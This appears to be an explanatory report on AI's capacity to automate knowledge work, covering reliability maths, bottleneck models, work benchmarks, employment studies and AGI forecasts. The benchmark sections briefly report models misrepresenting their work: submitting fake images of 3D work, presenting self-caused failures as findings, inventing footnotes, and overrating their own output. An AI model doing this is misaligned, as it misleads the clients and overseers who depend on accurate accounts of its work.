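In practice, agents can correct some of their mistakes. Suppose that a check catches 90% of errors and the agent then tries the step once more with the same 99% chance of success. The probability that it completes a step correctly rises to 99.89%, and its chance of completing all 100 steps rises to about 90%. This assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first. If the agent repeats its mistake half the time because it has misunderstood something, the chance of completing all 100 steps is 58%.

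| How the agent handles errors | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| No correction | 37% |
| Check catches 90% of errors; half of the second attempts fail | 58% |
| Check catches 90% of errors; 1% of the second attempts fail | 90% |

In practice, failures tend to cluster on particular tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would not have helped on the tasks it always failed. But an employer who knew which tasks it always completed could safely hand those over, which wouldn't be possible if errors were random.

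Employers often need more than 50% reliability. If the risk of an uncorrected error is the same for every minute of work, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 99% horizon of only about 35 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate. If METR is right and the 99% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 40 hours in this example after about 22 months, so requiring 99% reliability would delay automation by roughly two years.

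The second calculation concerns bottlenecks. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program helps only as much as the other parts allow. If p is the share of the original time that can go faster and s is how many times faster it goes, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI does 90% of a process 100 times faster. A 100-hour process would then take 10 hours for the human part and 0.9 hours for the AI part, making it about nine times faster overall. Even an infinitely fast AI would only make the process ten times faster.

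| Share of the process that AI does | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes the same point about the company's own work. It warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with measures such as how much code OpenAI's researchers write, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

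Economists have extended this reasoning to whole economies in what they call weak-link models. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017. In such models, the limit on growth comes from work that is essential and hard to improve, however productive everything else becomes. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for too little of another. A simple version is:

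output = (p × s^r + (1 − p))^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

Here p is the weight of the automated tasks in the economy, and s is the factor by which AI multiplies their output. When the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula is identical to Amdahl's law. At that elasticity, if AI multiplies the output of tasks with a weight of 50% by 100, total output roughly doubles. With an elasticity of 1 it grows tenfold, and with an elasticity of 2 it grows about 30-fold. The size of the effect therefore depends on whether plentiful, cheap legal drafts and software can make up for a shortage of, say, nurses or building permits, and engineers can't learn that from testing models.

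Weak links limit growth, but they don't protect the people whose work AI takes over. Farm machinery was very successful, and agriculture now employs less than 2% of American workers, down from around 40% in 1900, and makes up only about 1% of the economy. Most descendants of former farm workers do other jobs. Accountants could similarly lose their work to AI even if the economy grew quite slowly.

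The best reply to both Amdahl's law and the weak-link models is that p, the share of work that is automated, isn't fixed. Companies have a strong incentive to automate whatever still needs people, since that part takes the most time. Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. Davidson (2026) also argues in *Updates from METR report* that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of some AI research without being held back by a shortage of computing, which counts against the strongest bottleneck theories. A shortage may still develop later. The bottleneck argument therefore can't show by itself that AI won't automate the last 10%.

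### AI as normal technology

Even if AI becomes able to do most knowledge work, firms may take a long time to use it for that work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI will affect the economy in the same way as electricity or the internet, not that it is unimportant. They compare it to the industrial revolution.

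According to Narayanan and Kapoor, researchers first invent a method, then companies turn it into products, people start using them, and finally organisations and laws change to make good use of them. The last stages can take decades. Early electric factories replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners rearranged whole factories around small motors on individual machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI.

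Narayanan developed this view in a July 2026 lecture at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he says the framework is correct unless there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no milestone in a laboratory "will suddenly put us all out of work". He expects future jobs to be radically different, and he told his audience that this might be the best time to build skills that complement AI. He thinks people who neglect those skills because they assume AI will replace them could miss a great opportunity.

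He also said that researchers should set clear boundaries on what they hand over to AI, and that accepting its spread would cause a stronger political backlash. This fits his theory that people largely decide how a technology enters the economy. But an individual researcher or firm can't decide this alone. If a law firm keeps its junior lawyers on principle while its competitors use AI and charge half as much, its clients may switch to those competitors.

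The main reply is that AI, unlike an electric motor, may automate its own adoption. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company much as a new colleague would and uses the same email and software. The company wouldn't have to rebuild anything to use such an agent. The agent could also write the software that connects old systems, organize messy records and document how the office works, which are the jobs that slow adoption today. New firms could use AI from the first day and take customers from those that were slower to change.

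This reply is persuasive for back offices and software, where most of the delay is work that an agent could do. It is weaker for medicine, law and auditing. A hospital waits for years of safe results before it relies on a new system for diagnosis, and an agent can't produce those results quickly. Courts, regulators and insurers have to decide who pays when AI makes a mistake. More intelligence might help them choose better rules, but much of the delay comes from getting people to agree.

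### Where most of the disagreement lies

Few people in this debate deny that AI has improved quickly on software tasks. Disputes about cost mostly concern timing, because a shortage of computing power delays automation without ruling it out. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly address what happens after AI becomes capable, so someone could accept all four premises and still agree with them that jobs will change over decades.

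Most of the disagreement about the argument itself concerns the second and fourth premises, and centers on work that is hard to grade. If practice on checkable problems also improves judgment, AI may soon do most of what office workers do, and adoption will depend mainly on law and trust. If it doesn't, an agent might complete a year's worth of programming but still be unable to do a competent manager's job for a week. METR's judgment tests are among the few direct attempts to find out. But Faisal notes that METR has too few such tasks to tell how fast models are improving at them, and METR's Matt Putz says work of this kind is "much harder to study".

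## Tests on real work and employment figures

Researchers have built several tests from the kind of work people do for pay. Recent top scores on four of the best-known tests range from 41% to about 85%, but the percentages measure different things.

### Four tests of paid work

OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers the widest range of jobs, with 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied the files needed. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's version with the expert's without knowing which is which, and the AI's score is the share of comparisons that it wins or ties.

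Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the 2025 paper, 48%. OpenAI later reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and about 85% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article from June, reports that Claude Fable 5 led a variant called GDPval-AA. That variant ranks models against one another, so it doesn't measure how they compare with people.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI bought 240 finished projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. AI agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers. Human reviewers compared each result with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. They judged the best agent's work acceptable on 2.5% of the projects. The most common problem was poor quality, and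 many other submissions were incomplete or included files that didn't open properly.

By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese article about the Center's update. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of the rise. In the July round, a second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the instructions and sent the work back until it approved it or the money ran out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, three times the limit for other models. An employer could buy the same extra attempts and checking, so the gain in what AI can do is real, but they add to the cost.

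FrontierCode tests whether the maintainers of a software project would accept an AI's changes to it. Its maker, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. A solution scores zero if it has any fault that a maintainer would consider a reason to reject it, and otherwise earns a weighted score for quality (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A model that avoided such faults on 60% of tasks and averaged 80% for quality on those would score 48%, so the score understates how often the code is acceptable.

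Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks than the previous version and 43% more criteria that can block a solution. Some of the new criteria cover things a user would expect without asking. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of a program, a thorough programmer also fixes the same bug in a similar part. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% in October, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2 in November.

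Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It got one attempt and no human help.

Epoch's staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% in October. In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 reached 82%. Hong found that neither met the full standard on any task, but two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

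| Test | Tasks | Who judges the work | Pass mark | First top score | Later top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 44 occupations; 220 tasks are public | Professionals in the same occupation | At least as good as one expert's version | 48% (2025) | About 85% (April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects in 23 fields | Human reviewers | A reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
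| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | Software tests and marking schemes that maintainers designed | No fault that blocks acceptance, then marks for quality | 45.5% (October 2026) | 49.1% (November 2026) |
| Epoch's staff work | 11 tasks in five areas | Epoch's staff | Every requirement met | 65% of requirements (October 2026) | 82% of requirements (November 2026) |

### Why the scores differ so much

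GDPval tasks come with nearly everything needed to do them, while office workers often have to find out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it had to work out the missing context. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 matched GDPval's experts while AI's economic effects remained small, and attributes this gap to the tidy tasks that make a test easy to run.

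In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried using AI tools for untidy work. One task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. Claude struggled to copy the text. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, an AI web browser, copied the main text but invented the footnotes. Models have since improved at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 72.6% of tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, and took about 40 minutes per task.

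Measured success depends at least as much on the pass mark as on the context. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that rated AI's work from 1 to 9. In late 2025, models reached 7, or usable without edits, on about 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50% at any task length. An executive and a critic could therefore both quote the study accurately and give opposite impressions of the same work.

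An AI can also earn a high average score without finishing any task. If a report has ten requirements and an AI meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten in only 14% of reports. This is how Fable 5.2 could satisfy most of Epoch's requirements without completing a single task to the full standard. The missing requirements also tend to be the hard ones. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

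Epoch's standard is arguably too strict for comparing models with people. Ho usually gets many comments from colleagues on his drafts, whereas the models in the later test got one attempt. A new employee whose first draft met 82% of the requirements would probably keep the job and fix the rest. But in February, when Ho gave Claude about 40 comments on an article, it fixed some problems and introduced others, and he decided it would be easier to start again. How well a model responds to correction may matter more to an employer than the quality of its first draft, and none of the four headline scores measures it.

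FrontierCode may be demanding for a similar reason. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, partly because reviewers found rare cases that the original had missed. Some of the original human-written code might therefore fail too. Without a human score, no one can tell how far 49.1% is below a typical professional's score.

The tests also differ in who judges the work. GDPval's graders work in the occupation, but they choose between two documents and don't have to defend the legal brief in court or work within the budget for a year. A paying client is closer to bearing the consequences, and Epoch's staff would have to publish the result under their own names.

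AI judges would be much cheaper than people but are still unreliable. When the Center for AI Safety tried them on the Remote Labor Index, the judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold and that of Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5 times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its work, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D model itself. Epoch found in November that models rated their own output above better human work. A firm that relies on AI to check AI could therefore believe it had automated a task well before it had actually done so.

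Results also depend on which kinds of work are tested. The Remote Labor Index includes many projects in architecture, animation, audio and 3D design, and it leaves out projects that require talking to the client. Its low early scores partly reflected difficulty with specialised design software, so they are weak evidence about AI's ability to do bookkeeping. In METR's software tasks, those that took people longer were generally harder for AI, but the Index's July results showed no consistent pattern of this kind. That is a good reason to be careful about using METR's time horizons to make predictions about other occupations.

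In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. They argue that many ordinary tasks already can't justify the price of the best models. Their test instead has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, where better AI is worth most. This is a sensible way to compare the newest models, but GDPval's broad sample is more relevant to the claim that AI can do most knowledge work, because it better reflects what most office workers do.

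### Young workers in exposed occupations

To work out how many jobs AI has eliminated, economists have to estimate how many there would have been without it. Most begin with a measure of "exposure", such as the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could help people finish in half the time. They then compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones. But exposure doesn't predict whether a worker will lose a job to AI or become more productive with it.

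*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) presents the best-known evidence of harm to employment. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since generative AI became widespread. Employment of software developers in that age group was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations mostly held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to learn or get help.

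This study uses young workers in less exposed jobs at the same firm to estimate what would have happened without AI. If a firm shrinks because it lost a big customer, both groups are affected, and the comparison removes most of the effect. It can't remove the effects of other changes that hit exposed jobs in particular, and several changes may have done so. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, which made investors less willing to pay for growth. American tax law also began requiring companies to spread software development costs over several years.

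Critics also point out that hiring of software developers was already weakening before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that few firms could have reorganised their work around it within a few months. But the result held when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and computer occupations, which is hard to explain by a technology slump alone. AI and the end of the hiring boom probably each account for part of the 13% fall, but the study's design can't separate their effects.

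Analyses of other datasets have found opposite relationships between exposure to AI and unemployment. In August 2025, Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, found that unemployment had risen less among the most exposed workers than among the least exposed. The same month, Ozkan and Sullivan of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that more exposed occupations had larger increases in unemployment, with a correlation of 0.47. Neither analysis could separate AI's effect from other reasons office and manual jobs might diverge. Unemployment figures can also miss graduates who take a different job or stay at university because firms aren't hiring.

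Studies that compare firms come closer to measuring AI's actual use. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) identified firms that had advertised for staff to introduce generative AI. Junior employment fell at those firms relative to others, mainly because they hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. The comparison assumes that the adopting firms would otherwise have hired like the rest, which may be wrong if they were already planning to change. The Ramp and Revelio study found that firms spending heavily on AI grew faster overall, which is compatible with the fall in junior employment if those firms hired more experienced people.

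Danish data allow a better comparison for people who already have a job. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Workers whose employers didn't encourage chatbot use showed roughly what would have happened to the others without that encouragement. The paper ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 1%. But the records ended in 2024, before useful agents were common, and the study followed people who had jobs, so graduates who weren't hired would hardly affect its results.

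### Looking for a wider disruption

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, asked a broader question. In October 2025 Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, measured how much the mix of American occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release:

change in the mix = ½ × the sum of the changes in each occupation's share, ignoring plus and minus signs

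The index measures how much the mix of occupations has changed. If 3% of workers moved from office administration to nursing and nothing else changed, it would be 3%. The mix had changed about one percentage point more than it did over a comparable period during the spread of the internet, and part of that change had begun before ChatGPT's release. The Lab found no sign of a broad disruption.

The internet era is only a rough guide to what would have happened without AI, because the pandemic also moved many people between jobs. The method would detect an upheaval on the scale of Amodei's prediction, but it could easily miss job losses in a small group. Suppose 2.5 million Americans aged 22 to 25 work in the most exposed occupations, and 13% of those jobs disappear. That would affect 325,000 people, or 0.2% of US workers. The index would rise by only about 0.2 points if they all moved to other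 occupations, and the national unemployment rate would rise by about the same amount if they all became unemployed. The Canaries and Budget Lab results could therefore both be right.

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks what people use Claude for. Its January 2026 report found that in 49% of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, up from 36% a year earlier. This is evidence of adoption, but a task can count even if only a few people in the occupation use Claude for it. The data also excludes use of other companies' models and doesn't show whether anyone lost work.

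In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory used this kind of data to measure exposure by actual use. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. Workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than before to move into a new job in an exposed occupation, but the result was barely statistically significant. The comparison group was workers in jobs where people seldom used Claude, such as cooks and mechanics. Interest rates affect cooks and programmers differently, so this design isolates AI's effect less well than comparisons within a firm. Still, the sign of trouble again appears in the hiring of young people.

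### Layoffs, call centres and the November jobs report

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the layoffs attributed to AI are about 0.3% of the total.

The count of AI layoffs relies on each company to judge whether its layoffs would have happened without AI, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. The count also leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and workers they didn't replace, which seem to be the main ways young people have lost out. The first problem makes the count too high, the second makes it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

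Goldman also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 above its earlier trend. This assumes that employment would have followed that trend without the AI boom, which is reasonable for a sudden surge in building. More construction jobs could keep total employment steady, but they are little help to a laid-off copywriter who can't or doesn't want to work in construction. Many of these jobs will also end when the data centres are finished.

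Call centres are the clearest case so far of a whole industry shrinking. Revelio Labs, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), found that employment grew for more than ten years, peaked in December 2023 and had since fallen by 5.3%. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

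The 5.3% decline probably understates the change, because the industry might otherwise have kept growing. If it would otherwise have grown by, say, 3% a year, employment is now about 13% below where it would have been. But growth can also end without AI, for instance because customers start using apps instead of calling. Companies moving jobs abroad can't by itself explain the decline, even though it began in rich countries, because the world total fell too. AI is therefore a likely cause, though Revelio's figures show only that the decline coincided with the spread of chatbots.

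The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026) reports that Philippine contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their trade association. The growth could mean that AI complements these workers, or that companies are moving the calls AI doesn't handle to cheaper countries.

The US jobs report for November 2026 is the most recent evidence and the least informative about AI. Unemployment was 4.0%, and employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). The survey's margin of error is more than 100,000 jobs, so employment may well have risen. The report also doesn't show what employment would have been without AI, and stalled hiring could also come from interest rates, tariffs or lower immigration. The 4.0% rate does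 show that the kind of unemployment Amodei warned of has not happened yet.

### How high scores and few job losses fit together

The four tests provide evidence about AI's capability and, where someone has calculated it, its cost. Anthropic's usage data comes closest to measuring adoption, and the employment studies provide evidence about worker displacement.

Scores can rise quickly without eliminating many jobs, partly because employers save no money until scores pass a certain point. The projects in the Remote Labor Index cost about $600 on average. Suppose an AI attempt costs $150, the most Fable 5 could spend in July, and checking the result takes $60 of the client's time. If the work is unacceptable, the client still pays a freelancer the full $600.

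| Share of projects the AI completes | Expected cost per project | Compared with $600 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $795 | $195 more |
| 16.1% | $713 | $113 more |
| 41.3% | $562 | $38 less |
| 80% | $330 | $270 less |

The success rate rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026, but a client with these costs would still have spent less by hiring the freelancer. Using AI starts to save money at a success rate of 35%. Above that, each improvement immediately saves more, so job losses may not stay as slow as they have been. Clients would start using AI earlier for the projects it usually completes, if they could tell in advance which ones those were. Epoch, for example, now partly automates charts in its daily work. It removed simple charts from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try.

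Automating one task also changes the rest of the job. Ho gives the example of preparing for a podcast. If Claude became better than Epoch's staff at writing the questions, the hosts would still have to understand them and ask good follow-ups. He expected AI to manage each of his three test tasks by about early 2029, but he didn't expect to lose his job by then.

The Danish records end in 2024 and the original Canaries data in July 2025, when the best agent could complete very few of the Remote Labor Index projects. Anthropic released the model that can complete two-fifths of them on 9 November 2026. Employers have had less than a month to try it, so any effect on hiring will probably not appear in employment figures before 2027.

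## How forecasters weigh company statements

The head of an AI company has seen models that the public hasn't, and profits when people believe that AGI is close. Forecasters can account for both facts with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

### What a prediction is worth

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and a chief executive then predicts that it will. If AGI is coming, the executive probably knows enough to say so, perhaps with probability 0.9. But a company that needs investors and recruits might well make the same prediction if AGI isn't coming, perhaps with probability 0.6. The forecaster's new belief is:

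(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

In 1,000 hypothetical cases, AGI would arrive in 200, and a company executive would have predicted it in 180 of them. In the other 800, AGI would not arrive, but the executive would have predicted it in 480. Only 180 of the 660 predictions, or about 27%, would come true.

These probabilities are invented, but the result depends only on the ratio between them, here 1.5. If five leaders made the same prediction independently, the forecaster's belief would rise to 65%. But these leaders have similar incentives and financial ties to one another. If all five would make the prediction whenever one did, the other four would add no evidence and the forecaster's belief would stay at 27%.

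A leader who declines to predict AGI gives forecasters more information than one who predicts it. The probability of declining is 0.1 if AGI is coming and 0.4 if it isn't, so a forecaster's belief that AGI is coming falls from 20% to about 6%. This is why Altman's admission in May 2026 that he had been wrong about jobs deserved more weight than another bold forecast would have.

### Acts that cost something

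Forecasters can learn more from an act than from a statement if the act would be expensive for a company that didn't believe its own prediction. If a company would take some step with probability 0.8 when AGI is coming and 0.2 when it isn't, a forecaster who starts with a 20% probability that AGI is coming would use Bayes' rule to raise it to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%, after seeing the company take that step.

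Few of the things AI companies do are strong evidence that they believe their own predictions. Repeating a prediction in an interview costs them nothing, and they can use it to raise money. A long contract for computing power is stronger evidence because it commits the company to spending money, unless the company can cancel at short notice, as Anthropic can with SpaceX. Turning down revenue now to develop a later system would be stronger evidence still.

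OpenAI's April 2026 deal with Microsoft, however, is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't expect AGI to be verified soon. It agreed to keep paying Microsoft through 2030, even if it built AGI before then. Under the earlier deal, the payments would have ended once a panel verified AGI, so a company that expected to pass that test in 2028 would have given up something valuable by agreeing to the change. The evidence is weak because OpenAI got a cap on the payments and more freedom to sell elsewhere in return.

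Spending is the usual example of a costly act. Sarma and colleagues put the big technology companies' investment in AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year. The most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom received about $500 million over a decade. But Sarma and colleagues also warn that the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions, so the spending and the predictions aren't independent. Companies may also spend because they fear a rival getting there first. Nor do they have to think AGI is likely, since a 10% chance of a $2 trillion prize has an expected value of $200 billion, and a data centre can earn money from ordinary chatbots in the meantime.

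At best, spending shows what a company's leaders believe, and they can be wrong. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, suggested in Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*, that people who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to work at the companies. Suppose leaders sincerely expect AGI in 80% of the cases where it is coming and, because of this self-selection, in 50% of the cases where it isn't. Even perfect proof of their sincerity would raise a forecaster's belief that AGI is coming only from 20% to 29%. That proof would raise it to 50% only if leaders usually knew when AGI wasn't coming.

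### What the forecasters say

The best-known survey of AI researchers is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate was a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When the question was about automating every occupation, the median was 2116.

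The forecast dates for automating every task and every occupation ought to be close, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time it takes to deploy AI, but both questions told people to consider feasibility, not adoption. Perhaps respondents pictured problems like those in AI tests when asked about "every task", and nurses and judges when asked about "every occupation". Whatever the reason, a 69-year gap between the answers to two nearly equivalent questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

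The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more careful exercise with a panel of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) and 1,400 members of the public. Under the panel's strict definition of AGI, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

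*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts that a panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

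The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't happen this century, so it doesn't mean that "experts expect AGI by 2050". Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which isn't quite the same as whether AGI exists. The institute corrected an earlier report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found an error involving a question of this type.

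Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast and earn points for accuracy, has much earlier dates. Barnett (2020), who later co-founded Mechanize, wrote its main question on AGI. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to expose it, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and show robotic skills. In November 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave 15 April 2030 as the estimate of about 1,900 forecasters, compared with October 2033 a year earlier. An older copy of the page, from when it had about 1,500 forecasters, also gives April 2030, so the estimate moved more than three years later and then back.

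The most aggressive forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superhuman. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his estimate to around 2030. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

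The group's August model shows how much can depend on trusting insiders. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the main input is how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. The simple version assumes that the gain (this speed-up minus one) grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) / (present − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current speed-up of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028. His current figure was a compromise between an internal survey in April, in which Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4, and a METR study that found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thought too low.

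| Present speed-up | Whose figure | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | Top of METR's range | May 2029 |

With everything else equal, the choice between the staff's estimate and METR's moves the date by about 20 months.

On 10 November the group revised its forecasts again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning a system so capable that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human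 researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance before 2029.

That is a large change to base on one rough estimate. METR said a speed-up from 1.3 to 3 wouldn't surprise it, and at the low end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. But other forecasters moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, expected very rapid progress soon. Mowshowitz also noted many sceptics.

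| Forecast | When | What has to happen | Median or best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | 2023 | The same for every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
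| Metaculus | November 2026 | One system passes four kinds of test, including robotics | April 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI alone is better for research than the best people without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

### How much comes from definitions

In an April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues show that differences in definition explain much of the spread in forecasts. Besides the 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey, they found that asking about the same definition in different ways can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. Some forecasters may also be predicting capability and others its effects, so a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

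Differences in definition don't fully explain why forecasters disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also considered an unusually clear question, whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert put the chance at 60%, but a quarter of the experts said at least 81% and another quarter said 30% or less.

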